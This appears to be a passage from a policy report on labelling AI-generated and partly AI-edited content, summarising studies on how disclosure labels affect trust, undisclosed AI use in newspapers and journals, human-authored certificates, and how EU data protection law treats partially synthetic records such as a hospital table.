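Small differences in a label's wording can also suggest bad intentions. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study by Epstein and colleagues in which people correctly connected both "AI generated" and "AI manipulated" with AI. They took "manipulated" on its own, and "deepfake", to mean that somebody wanted to mislead them.

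Höltervennhoff and colleagues also held online group discussions, each lasting little more than an hour, with 18 people from the EU and the US. The participants found partly edited images harder to deal with than generated ones. A few thought that minor edits, such as an enhanced background, needed no label. Others wanted a label for every AI edit, because it is hard to judge when an edit has changed the meaning. Some suggested a separate label such as "edited with AI", but one worried that this would make the system too complicated. The people who drafted and commented on the EU's Code had much the same disagreement.

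Another option is to show what the person did. *More Human or More AI?* (2026), a paper on disclosure designs for news, argues that this prevents readers from assuming AI worked alone. It also cites evidence that readers want to know where a text came from even if a person has reviewed it, the case the EU exempts.

### Stating how much AI contributed

Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, varied the stated share of AI from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Their 261 participants in Japan read texts such as a news report, a diary entry and a letter to a friend in hospital, and rated the author. The researchers then told them that a certain percentage of the text "was generated or edited by AI", highlighted those sentences, and asked them to rate the author again. A model had written every text, so versions of the same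 text differed only in the stated share.

Ratings of the author's trustworthiness, competence and likability all fell further as the stated AI share rose. Participants' comments suggest that attitudes changed gradually, with no obvious cutoff. Of 183 comments that described the AI's role as appropriate help, 125 were about texts with a stated AI share below 50%. Of 103 that complained about the author's lack of effort, 77 were about texts at 50% or above. The type of text also mattered. One participant doubted the sincerity of an apology because AI had contributed 10% of it.

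The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, since asking people to rate the same author twice suggests to them that their opinion should change. The wording also combined generation with editing, so a participant who read "30%" could not tell whether the model had written six sentences or only corrected their commas.

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory study in which forty people read news articles that a model had either slightly adjusted or largely written. Some articles had no notice, some had one line, and some had a paragraph describing the AI's tasks and the human review. Only the detailed notice lowered trust and the number of people willing to subscribe. Even so, about two thirds of the participants preferred it.

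The result is weaker evidence against detailed notices than it looks. For the slightly adjusted articles, the one-line notice mentioned only "an extra layer to the editing process", while the detailed notice listed structuring, language refinement and suggestions for fact-checking, which sounds like a larger contribution. Readers may therefore have reacted to how much AI seemed to have been used as well as to the length of the notice. With 40 participants, the study could also have missed a small loss of trust caused by the one-line notice.

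*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) tested unlabelled posts that AI had altered and found no significant loss of trust. The penalty in the other experiments therefore seems to come from readers learning that AI was involved, rather than from anything they notice in the text. Prompts that added new material could even make a post seem more credible, although nobody had verified the additions.

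### Describing the process and warning about harm

A label can explain how an item was made, or it can warn that the item may mislead. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of label in experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw a social media post with an AI-generated image that fact-checkers or journalists had found misleading. The researchers measured effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people's answers vary.

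In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 SD, which would move an average participant to about the 44th percentile of those who saw no label. "Manipulated" reduced it by 0.27 SD, which would move them to about the 39th. In the second experiment, a label that mentioned AI and warned that the image could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34 SD. Labels that only mentioned AI had little effect on whether people said they would share or like the post.

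Every image in these experiments was both AI-generated and misleading, so readers were always right to believe the post less. Mixed items are often one but not the other. The table applies both kinds of label to versions of the photograph in example B.

| Photograph | Does it need a notice about AI? | Does it need a warning? |
|---|---|---|
| AI adds a strip of empty pavement at the edge | Perhaps | No |
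| AI removes a police van from a demonstration | Yes | Yes |
| An editor removes the police van by hand | No | Yes |
| Nobody edits the picture, but the caption gives the wrong city | No | Yes |

*Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, includes a real case of this kind among its test images. Someone had altered a photograph of the activist Greta Thunberg so that her "Free Palestine" sign carried an obscene slogan about Israel. The researchers put it among their AI images but acknowledge that it could be traditional photo editing. They write that "AI-generated" might itself be misleading for such a picture, and that "misleading" might be the better label.

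Labelling an image as AI-generated can make viewers less likely to believe the claim posted with it, whether the claim is true or false. In a survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 1,354 people judged 24 posts that combined human-made or AI-generated images with true or false claims. Participants correctly identified false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one. But the groups who saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims with AI images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw no labels.

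*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports that, in two experiments with 11,044 people, labels on AI images lowered belief in political news posts even when the claims were true. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* describes a study in China in which 433 people read posts about food safety and disease. AI disclosure labels reduced trust in the true posts and increased it in the false ones.

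Labels do not weaken all content. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested 1,601 Americans and found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive (*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*). One possible explanation is that readers can judge an argument for a policy on its reasons, whoever wrote it, but have to trust the source of a factual claim in a headline. If so, labels would be most damaging for news, where the EU's duty to label text mainly applies.

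Many readers evidently treat a label about the origin of content as a judgement of whether it can be trusted, which the EU's Code does not intend. If a newspaper labelled the photograph with the extra pavement, some readers would probably doubt the accompanying report for no good reason.

### Whether unlabelled items gain credibility

People who learn that a platform labels AI images may assume that an image without a label is real. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this on 877 Instagram users in Germany. Everyone saw twelve posts, six with authentic photographs and six with AI-generated or altered images. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images carried a label.

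The "AI-generated" label reduced the perceived authenticity of the images that carried it by 0.091 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seeing labels raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled images by 0.019, about a fifth as much. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found an increase for unlabelled images. In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, participants who saw labels were more likely to believe false claims that accompanied human-made photographs.

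The claim therefore has fair support for images, although the effect is small. Its importance depends on what share of AI images a platform labels. Suppose a feed contains 100 misleading AI images and the German figures apply to all of them. If the platform labels 50, the perceived authenticity of those images falls by a total of 4.55 (50 × 0.091), and that of the other 50 rises by 0.95 (50 × 0.019). If it labels only 10, the fall is 0.91 and the rise is 1.71, so the labels do more harm than good. The two effects balance when the platform labels about 17% of the images.

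This calculation is probably too pessimistic about low coverage, because people who rarely see a label have less reason to draw conclusions from its absence. Some of the added credibility also goes to authentic photographs, which deserve it. When Pawelczyk and colleagues analysed unlabelled authentic photographs and unlabelled AI images separately, credibility rose by 0.024 for the photographs and 0.011 for the AI images, and only the first increase was statistically significant.

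For partly edited material, legal exemptions from labelling have the same effect on viewers as missed labels. A viewer who trusts unlabelled photographs does not know that the law allowed some AI edits without a notice, or that an editor removed something by hand.

### Meta's "Made with AI" label

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, found in 2024 that one label was poorly suited to covering both generated and edited pictures. It introduced the "Made with AI" label in May, according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, a case study that Meta submitted. Photographers soon found the label on pictures they had taken with a camera.

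Meta had applied its "Made with AI" label based on signals that editing programs write into a file. These signals follow the C2PA and IPTC standards, according to The Decoder's *Meta responds to criticism, changes 'Made with AI' label to 'AI info'*. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* reports that the photography site PetaPixel found that using Photoshop's generative fill on a "tiny speck" was enough to trigger the label. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, saw the label on a picture he had taken on film at a basketball game 40 years earlier. He suspected that Adobe's cropping tool had triggered it, according to APH Networks' *Instagram's 'Made with AI' label swapped out for 'AI info'*.

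The speck and basketball examples show different faults. Generative fill uses AI, so the metadata was right to record it, but the label wrongly changed "edited with AI" to "made with AI". If cropping alone triggered the label on Souza's basketball picture, the metadata itself was misleading, and better wording on Instagram could have hidden the problem but not fixed it.

Meta changed the wording to "AI info" that summer and let people click for an explanation. The label no longer wrongly implied that photographers had made their images with AI, mainly because the new wording was so vague, but viewers who did not click also learned less than before. Digital Camera World's *Meta updates its "Made with AI" labels after backlash* criticized the explanation for still using the phrase "made with AI" and for offering only a few options, such as that the image might be entirely generated or edited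 with AI tools.

Meta now puts an "AI info" label on ads that its own generative tools create or "materially" edit. Resizing and colour correction do not trigger the label. It is usually inside a menu, but it moves next to the word "Sponsored" if the picture contains a photorealistic AI-generated person. Meta can separate these cases fairly easily because it knows which of its features the advertiser used. With a file from someone else's program, it has only the metadata, and Meta acknowledges in *Labeling AI Content* that its labels may miss some AI-edited posts.

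### AI use and disclosure in American newspapers

The largest count of AI use in newspapers comes from Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They ran Pangram's detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. It classed 5.24% as AI-generated and 3.98% as mixed. Some of the researchers work for Pangram, but GPTZero's detector gave the same result on 88% of a test sample.

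Pangram flagged AI use in 9.3% of articles at newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. Articles that mixed human and AI writing were more typical of the national press. They made up about 86% of the flagged opinion pieces in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, and many of the authors were outside contributors.

"Mixed" is narrower here than in the EU's first draft taxonomy. Pangram applies it to articles in which some segments look human-written and others look AI-generated. An article that a model reworded throughout might count as AI-generated, and a lightly polished one might count as human. The 3.98% therefore estimates the share of articles with distinguishable human and AI passages, which are only one kind of semi-synthetic text.

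The researchers checked 200 flagged articles by hand, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed AI use. Allowing for sampling error, the true disclosure rate among flagged articles is probably between about 2% and 7%. Twelve of the newspapers had a public policy that allowed AI, two had one that prohibited it, and 186 had no public policy that the researchers could find.

This was legal in most cases, because the United States has no general duty to label news text, and even the EU would exempt articles that an editor had properly reviewed. Many of the generated articles probably had no such review. The researchers separately checked 200 articles and found invented or incorrect claims in 41 of the 100 that Pangram classed as AI-generated and in 5 of the 100 that it classed as human.

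Russell and colleagues recommend that newspapers publish which uses of AI they allow without disclosure, such as grammar checks, which they allow with disclosure, such as heavy rewriting, and which they forbid. They also suggest that reporters log their use of AI as they write. With a log, the reporter in example A would at least not have to remember weeks later which request changed her opening paragraph.

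### Declarations in scientific papers

Scientific journals are a better test of self-reporting because most already have a rule. Of 97 neurology journals whose guidelines mention AI, 96 require authors to disclose its use, according to *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals*. Few papers contain a disclosure:

- *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025) searched the full text of 164,000 papers. Of about 75,000 published since 2023, only 76, or 0.1%, disclosed AI use, as *Lexical Diffusion* reports.
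- *Lexical Diffusion* itself found disclosures in 28 of 633 articles in an ophthalmology journal, or 4.4%.
- *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* found them in 51 of 2,046 articles, or 2.5%.
- *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found them in 1.1% of engineering articles from 2024 and 3.7% of those from 2025.

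These rates differ partly because the researchers used different search methods and publishers ask for disclosure in different ways. In engineering, the disclosures were concentrated at Elsevier, which asks for a separate declaration in the manuscript. The study concludes that the share "largely records where authors are asked to declare". Authors can forget a general policy they have read, but they have to write something under a heading about AI.

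Actual AI use is harder to count than disclosed use. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) applied a detector to articles in *JAMA Network Open*, a medical journal with a disclosure policy. By March 2025, the detector flagged 11.2% of articles, but only a small number acknowledged AI use. Before AI chatbots became popular, the detector had flagged between 0% and 2.2% of articles a month, so false alarms explain at most a modest part of the gap.

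The same detector flagged only 40% of the papers whose authors acknowledged using a language model. In the other 60%, the use may have been too light to reach the detector's threshold, or the detector may have missed it. Subtracting declared use from detected use therefore does not give the number of authors who broke the rules, because some declared use goes undetected and some flagged authors may have done nothing that their journal required them to declare.

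Disclosure statements are often uninformative. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found the same statement in 95 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The statement limited the model's contribution to "improving the linguistic quality of the paper". Almost half of the ICLR disclosures listed tasks for which the authors had not used AI, although the people surveyed considered that the least necessary detail.

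### The loss of trust after disclosure

People who admit to using AI may be trusted less. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility*, describe 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In results reported in the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he or she used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

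The loss of trust was smaller among people with a favourable view of technology, but it did not disappear. According to the summary of *The transparency dilemma*, neither framing the disclosure differently nor making it mandatory prevented the loss. These findings should worry lawmakers who hope that a universal duty to disclose would remove the stigma, though the experiments could not test how people would react after years of seeing such notices everywhere.

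The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* reports that people lose even more trust when somebody else exposes their AI use than when they disclose it themselves. Disclosure is therefore the better choice for a person who expects to be caught. Few authors have much reason to expect that, because disclosures are few and checks are rare.

Some authors also fear that disclosing AI use will affect how reviewers judge their work. Matsubara (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* that journals rarely state how they evaluate a disclosure, so someone who submits a well-written manuscript may worry that admitting to help with the language will lower its score.

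### Why the mildest category is attractive

Labels with several categories of AI use let a nervous author admit to some of that use without admitting to all of it. Suppose a model drafted half of a paper and the author must decide what to declare. In this example, with invented figures, trust falls by 5 points if the author admits only to polishing, by 20 if the author admits to drafting, and by 30 if someone exposes a false or missing declaration.

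| Declaration | Chance of exposure | Average loss of trust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 9 |
| "AI polished the language" | 5% | 6.25 |
| "AI drafted half the text" | None | 20 |

Falsely claiming that AI only polished the text carries the smallest penalty. If the chance of exposing silence were only 10%, silence would carry a penalty of 3 points and be the best choice. Better detectors would therefore lead some authors who would have stayed silent to claim polishing, but hardly any to tell the truth, because detectors are poor at showing that a model did more than polish. With these figures, honesty is the better choice only if the chance of exposing an understatement is above 60%.

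The argument holds only if a milder description reduces trust less. Nakano and colleagues found that the loss of trust grew with the stated share of AI, and in the experiment with three labels, participants rated content labelled "AI-assisted" as more credible than content labelled "AI-generated". Schilke and Reimann found that framing does not prevent the loss, but framing could still affect how large the loss is.

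Actual declarations fit the prediction. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reviewed 150 disclosure statements in scientific papers and found that 71% reported using AI to help prepare the manuscript, largely for grammar, flow and formatting. This does not prove that anyone understated their use, because polishing may be the most common use. Authors who copied the same sentence into 95 submissions may all have been telling the truth.

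People can also choose the mildest category in good faith. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) found that readers consider disclosure necessary more often than writers do. When the writer had used AI with little deliberate intent, readers thought disclosure more necessary and writers thought it less so. A reporter who asked AI for corrections and accepted a new opening sentence along with them may feel she has nothing to declare.

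Forms that ask only whether the author used AI make this worse, because "yes" covers every degree of use. *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Aldawsari, 2026) proposes that the detail required should depend on the risk. Asking about specific acts, such as whether the model added any claims, would also help. Authors would have less room to interpret their own conduct charitably, and their drafts could later show that an answer was false.

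### Certificates for human-made work

Publishers could label work made without AI instead of labelling AI material, and there is some demand for this. In the experiment by Nakano and colleagues, some participants who were told that a text was 0% AI praised the author's skill and sincerity, although a model had written it. In an experiment with 2,870 UK adults, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) found that many believed a real news photograph was synthetic. Those who did were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter. Book reviewers on Amazon can also suspect any title of being AI-generated, as *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) points out, because nothing on the page proves otherwise.

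The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, began certifying books by its members as "Human Authored" in January 2025 and opened the scheme to all authors of books published in the US in March 2026. Members certified about 5,000 titles during the trial, according to AI CERTs, a training company. The Authors Guild's *Human Authored Certification* requires that a person wrote the text, but allows minimal uses of AI such as checking spelling and grammar. Non-members pay $10 per title and must verify their identity.

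The exception again raises the question of where assistance ends. Correcting a novel's grammar is allowed and generating a chapter is not, but an author who had a model smooth every paragraph would have to decide what "minimal" means. Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Rolls Out Human Authored Certification Program* (2025) also lists brainstorming as a permitted use. A novelist could therefore take her plot from a chatbot and still qualify if she wrote every sentence herself. This fits a certificate about the text, but some readers would expect the story to be hers too.

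The certificate is based on the author's own declaration. The identity check confirms who made it, and a public database lets anyone confirm that a registration number is genuine. Neither shows how the author wrote the book. Dated drafts would be stronger evidence, but someone could fake them by typing out a model's text a few pages at a time and revising it.

A certificate makes it riskier for an author to lie about using AI. A dishonest author who signs a licence restricting the logo to human-written books has made a specific false statement in their own name, which is harder to excuse than saying nothing about AI. That may deter a writer with a reputation to lose. It will do less to deter somebody who publishes dozens of generated books under invented names, though the identity check and the fee make this harder.

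Certificates could also reduce the undeserved credibility that unlabelled items gain. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite earlier fact-checking research in which unmarked headlines gained credibility when others carried warnings, but lost that gain when some headlines were labelled "verified". "Human-made" labels might have the same effect, but honest authors who had not applied for one would then come under suspicion. Neither label would suit the restructured swimming-pool article, which relies too much on AI for a certificate and too much on the reporter's work to be called "AI-generated".

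## Partly synthetic records in data protection law

Data protection law concerns the people an item describes, whereas labels and certificates concern how it was made. For the hospital table in example C, it therefore matters whether anyone could work out which patient a row belongs to. The artificial ages and postcodes make this harder, but the diagnoses are real.

### Fully synthetic, partially synthetic and hybrid data

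Statistical offices hold confidential answers that researchers want to analyse. In 1993 the statisticians Donald Rubin and Roderick Little each proposed a way to publish substitute data instead.

Rubin's idea extends imputation by treating everyone the survey had missed as a gap to fill:

1. The statistician fits a model to the real answers, such as how diagnoses vary with age and area.
2. The model draws invented answers for the people outside the survey.
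3. The statistician publishes a random sample of the invented answers, usually in several versions so that researchers can see how much the results vary.

The published data is fully synthetic. Today a machine-learning model often learns the patterns in a table and produces new rows directly. According to *Privacy by design in big data* (2015), the data preserves only the relationships that the statistician chose in advance, so an analysis of a small subgroup may fail.

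Little's approach keeps a row for each real person and replaces only some of the values. *Anonymization*, a 2024 review, describes a version in which the statistician chooses the sensitive columns, trains a model to predict them from the other columns, and overwrites the real values with the predictions. A neighbour who knows a patient's age and postcode could still find the right row but would read an invented diagnosis.

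Example C instead replaces the columns that help people find a patient and keeps the sensitive column, the diagnoses. The neighbour can no longer search by age or postcode, but anyone who finds the row in another way will read the patient's real diagnoses. *PSInference* (2025) notes that a statistician can also replace individual values. For example, they could replace only the ages of the few patients over 100.

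"Hybrid" has two meanings. In *A Novel Taxonomy for Navigating and Classifying Synthetic Data in Healthcare Applications* (2024), a hybrid dataset contains whole real records alongside whole synthetic ones, as when a hospital adds 500 invented patients to 1,000 real ones. Its privacy risk is often the highest of the three types of synthetic data, because complete real records remain. In the older meaning, software blends each real record with a synthetic one. An equal blend of a real age of 44 and a synthetic age of 52 would give 48.

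### One patient among 1,000

Suppose the hospital in example C is the only one in an area of 200,000 people. The table covers everyone it treated in March and lists all of each patient's diagnoses. Type 2 diabetes appears in 80 rows. A metabolic disease that affects one person in 100,000 appears in one row, together with depression.

The patient in that row is 44, but the generated age is 61 and the postcode is for a different part of town. A colleague who knows about his metabolic disease can ignore both columns, search for the disease and learn that he also has depression.

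| What the colleague knows | Candidates | Chance of matching the patient to the right row |
|---|---|---|
| He has diabetes and was in hospital in March | 80 rows | 1 in 80 |
| He has the rare disease, but perhaps was not in hospital | 1 row, about 2 people in the area | About 1 in 2 |
| He has the rare disease and was in hospital in March | 1 row | Practically certain |

The generated columns do protect the patients with diabetes. If the hospital had published the real values, most of the 80 patients would have had a unique combination of age and postcode, because there are 60 possible ages and 20 postcodes.

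The false age might mislead a colleague who did not know it was artificial, but the hospital cannot rely on this because researchers need to know which columns to trust. The generated age may also be close to the patient's real age of 44 if the model predicts age from diagnosis and was trained on only one patient with the disease.

*Confidentiality and linked data* (2019) acknowledges that the columns that still hold real data might identify people, but judges the risks in the files released by then to be relatively small. That judgement may be too optimistic now, since the EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of finding and combining public information, such as a fundraising page that names a patient and his disease.

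### Leaks from a fully synthetic table

If the hospital generated the diagnoses too, the records would be fully synthetic. But a generator can memorise some of the records it learns from, as *Beyond Privacy* (2023) warns. It might produce a row with the patient's true age and postcode, his rare disease and his depression, which would disclose his record even though every value was generated.

Patients with unusual conditions are at greater risk. The generator has 80 examples of patients with diabetes to learn from, but only one of a patient with the metabolic disease, so the easiest way to imitate such a patient is to copy that one record. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) similarly argue in *Position* that rare and minority records are more exposed.

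A synthetic record can also match a real person by coincidence. A generated record of a 30-year-old with a broken wrist, for example, will resemble those of several real people. The PHG Foundation's *Synthetic health data, real regulatory challenge* asks whether data protection law should apply if the person was not in the training data, or whether the match is more like a chance resemblance in a work of art.

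The EDPB's draft guidelines suggest distinguishing the two by producing the data with and without the person's record and comparing what someone could infer from each version. Because generators work partly at random, the hospital would have to repeat the test. If the patient's row appeared in 40 of 100 runs with his record and in none without it, the generator would be copying his record. If the row appeared in three of 100 runs either way, the match would be a coincidence.

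Differential privacy makes a similar comparison part of the method. It adds carefully measured random noise so that one person's presence or absence has little effect on the result, as Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2026) explain in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law*. The protection depends on the amount of noise. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* cites an experiment in which attackers could tell with high accuracy whose records a generator had used, even though it was designed to protect privacy. More noise would help but also make the data less accurate, and the rare disease might disappear from the table.

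Many developers instead measure how similar the synthetic rows are to the real ones. *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data* advises against this and recommends testing whether an attacker can infer that a person's record was in the original data, or infer something sensitive about that person. In example C, the average similarity score for 1,000 rows would barely change if one of them were an exact copy of a real row.

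### The legal test

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), data is personal if it relates to an identified or identifiable person, whether or not the information is real. Freshfields says that even made-up data is probably personal if it relates to an identifiable individual, so an invented diagnosis beside a real patient's name would be personal data.

Whether people can be identified from data depends partly on who holds it. The leading case is *EDPS v SRB*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte without having told them it would. The court held that coded data is not automatically personal for every recipient, because a recipient may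 have no realistic way to identify anyone. But the agency still had to tell the shareholders and creditors about Deloitte, because it could identify them when it collected their comments.

For example C, the result depends on the recipient's role:

- The table is personal data for the hospital, which still has the original records.
- A research institute that decides for itself how to use the table can rely on its own ability, or inability, to identify patients.
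- A company that analyses the table on the hospital's instructions must treat it as personal data, because the EDPB applies the hospital's perspective to both.

If the institute is likely to pass the table to someone who can identify a patient, the table becomes personal data for the institute too. Even an anonymous synthetic table is usually made from real records, so the hospital needs a legal basis for generating it.

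Under the EDPB's draft, data is anonymous if it meets three criteria, and data that fails any of them needs further analysis. The table uses the law firm William Fry's summary for the second criterion.

| Criterion | Requirement | Example C |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | No unique combination of values relates to a single person | Fails because of the rare disease |
| No Linkage | No record is linkable, with certainty or high likelihood, to the same person's record in another dataset | Fails if a patient register contains the same rare diagnosis |
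| No Inference | Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person from the data | Fails if the colleague can learn about the depression |

Nearly every row in example C is unique because of its generated age and postcode, but an invented age does not identify anyone. It would therefore be sensible to apply the first criterion only to the diagnoses.

The likelihood of identification must be insignificant, though not necessarily zero, for every person in the dataset. If one of the 1,000 patients remains identifiable, the hospital must treat the whole table as containing personal data unless it handles that row separately. It could delete the row or replace the diagnosis with a broader one that 12 patients share, such as "metabolic disorder". Either change would make the table useless to someone studying the rare disease.

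Whether a record is anonymous also depends on who can access it. In one of the EDPB's examples, a research institute keeps a table of diagnoses under strict security. Relatives could recognise a patient in it, but the institute concludes that they are extremely unlikely to see a leaked copy. By the same reasoning, example C might be anonymous when held by a secure institute but not when published on a public website. A contract that forbids re-identification can support security measures but cannot replace them.

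The EDPB accepted comments on the draft until 30 October 2026 and does not appear to have adopted a final version yet.

### The proposed new definition of personal data

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The new wording would have stated more explicitly that information can be personal for one organisation and not for another. The Commission presented this as taking account of the court's case law.

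In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, expressed what the National Law Review called "marked unease". Later that month, a leaked draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, left out the new definition, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Council's negotiating position of 21 October keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the GDPR's current definition continues to apply.

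An explanatory passage in the Commission's proposal, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), treats identification as unlikely where the law prohibits it, and gives EU rules for users of health data as an example. A researcher who received example C under those rules would have had a stronger argument that it was anonymous. The proposal would have made little difference to a table on a public website, where the patient's colleague could look him up.

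### Beduschi's argument for rules on all synthetic data

Beduschi (2024), in *Synthetic data protection*, argues that synthetic data strains a law that divides all data into personal and non-personal. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The GDPR applies only to personal data.
2. Partially synthetic and hybrid datasets contain information about identifiable people, so it applies to them. Fully synthetic datasets are in principle anonymous.
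3. Some fully synthetic datasets still carry a risk of re-identification, and it is unclear how much risk makes the GDPR apply.
4. Synthetic data can also do harm without identifying anyone, for example by misleading the public or reproducing bias.

She concludes that there should be clear guidelines for all synthetic data, including data that is not personal. Under these guidelines, organisations would label the data, explain how they generated it, make someone accountable for it and guard against unfair effects. She is sceptical of exempting data below a fixed level of risk, because organisations would need a reliable way to measure that risk and could face heavy fines if they got it wrong.

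The opposing view is that the identifiability test already deals with mixtures, because whether somebody can identify a person can be decided without counting real and artificial values. Cofone and colleagues similarly argue that regulators should focus on the risks of using data, not on whether it is "real" or synthetic. Regulators outside the EU have also managed without a separate category. According to *Protecting patient privacy in tabular synthetic health data*, the authorities in the UK, Singapore and South Korea treat synthetic data as non-personal only if it meets certain conditions.

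The opposing view is stronger on the scope of the GDPR. Beduschi's second step is too broad given the later court ruling, because a partially synthetic table containing only common diagnoses could be anonymous for an outside researcher. The EDPB's draft also weakens the third step, since a small remaining risk no longer automatically brings a dataset under the GDPR.

But the draft does not give a figure for "insignificant", so a hospital cannot be sure where the limit lies. A 1 in 2 chance of finding the right row is presumably too high, and 1 in 80 may be acceptable. *Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health Research* adds that no robust, objective method exists for certifying that a synthetic dataset is different enough from the original to be anonymous. This difficulty also affects older methods of anonymisation, so it is a weak reason for giving synthetic data its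 own legal category.

Beduschi's fourth step is right, but it does not show that data protection law should provide the remedy. If a synthetic dataset under-represents women's heart attacks, a diagnostic tool trained on it may harm women whom nobody could identify from the data. Rules on the quality of medical software would address this harm more directly. Beduschi acknowledges the criticism that abandoning the division between personal and non-personal data could cause confusion and weaken the GDPR.

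Turner (2026), in a paper for Statistics Netherlands, describes how researchers use the same terms for different things. Someone who takes "dummy data" to mean arbitrary placeholders might publish, without checking, a dataset that a colleague derived from sensitive records. *The Urgency of Standards for Synthetic Data* (Momha, 2026) proposes documenting the generator, its assumptions, the intended uses and the results of any tests. California already requires developers to disclose synthetic data used in AI training, but a hospital that shares a table needs to describe it in more detail.

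The description of the table in example C should at least state that the diagnoses are real and the other two columns are generated. But the patient's colleague could then also learn which columns to ignore, so the hospital should make the table safe even when it is accurately labelled. The EDPB's test supports this, because it includes knowledge of the anonymisation process in the information that an attacker may use.

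### Grouping data by source and method

*Rethinking Synthetic Data definitions* (Vallevik, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) argues against the traditional division into fully synthetic, partially synthetic and hybrid data. It traces the division to a 2017 article that drew on a 2008 book, though the book did not contain the three categories. The categories overlap because "fully" and "partially" describe what is in a dataset, while "hybrid" originally referred to a technique for making one.

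They propose three groups based on where the synthetic values come from and how closely they follow real ones. The table applies the groups to different ways of generating the ages in example C.

| How the hospital generates the ages | Group | What the rare patient's generated age reveals |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor invents typical ages from experience | Knowledge-based | Practically nothing |
| Software moves each real age up or down by at most three years | One-to-one derived | His real age to within three years |
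| A model learns the pattern of ages and draws new ones | Real-data inspired | Usually little, unless the model memorised him |

The grouping helps the hospital decide what to test. It should check whether someone could reverse the calculation used to make one-to-one data, and whether a trained model has copied anyone's data. Vallevik and colleagues stress that the risk is never automatically zero for the third group, although it is generally lower than for the second.

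The grouping does not determine whether example C is safe, because the diagnoses are equally real in all three versions. Vallevik and colleagues accept this and keep the distinction between fully and partially synthetic datasets alongside their own. The third group also includes both generators with strong differential privacy and generators with none, so a regulator would still need to know how the hospital had protected the data.

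### Synthetic data in the AI Act's rules on bias

The GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of data, which include data about health and ethnicity. This can make it hard to check whether an AI system works worse for some groups than for others. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, therefore allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. One condition is that providers could not do this effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.

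The AI Act requires organisations to explore synthetic alternatives before they process personal data, but only for special categories of data and only for work on bias. The rule also allows for cases where synthetic data is not good enough. Momha describes the requirement more broadly, as applying to personal data in general.

Synthetic data will often be an inadequate substitute for real records. Suppose a company trains a system to recognise a skin disease on 1,000 photographs, of which 30 show dark skin. It could use those 30 to generate another 270. But if none of the 30 shows the disease at an early stage, the generated pictures are unlikely to show it correctly, and the company could not use them to discover that the system misses early cases in dark-skinned patients. Cofone and colleagues note more generally that added data improves a dataset only if the assumptions behind the added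 data are reliable. In this case, the company would have a good argument for using real patients' photographs.

The condition in the AI Act mentions synthetic data as an alternative to sensitive personal data, but partially synthetic data can be both. Example C contains health data about the patient with the rare disease as long as he remains identifiable. The EDPB cites a court ruling that a dataset mixing special-category and other personal data counts entirely as special-category data if the parts cannot be processed separately. A provider that wanted to use the table to correct bias would then need the exception, even though two of the table's three columns are synthetic.

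## Partly synthetic text in training-data disclosure

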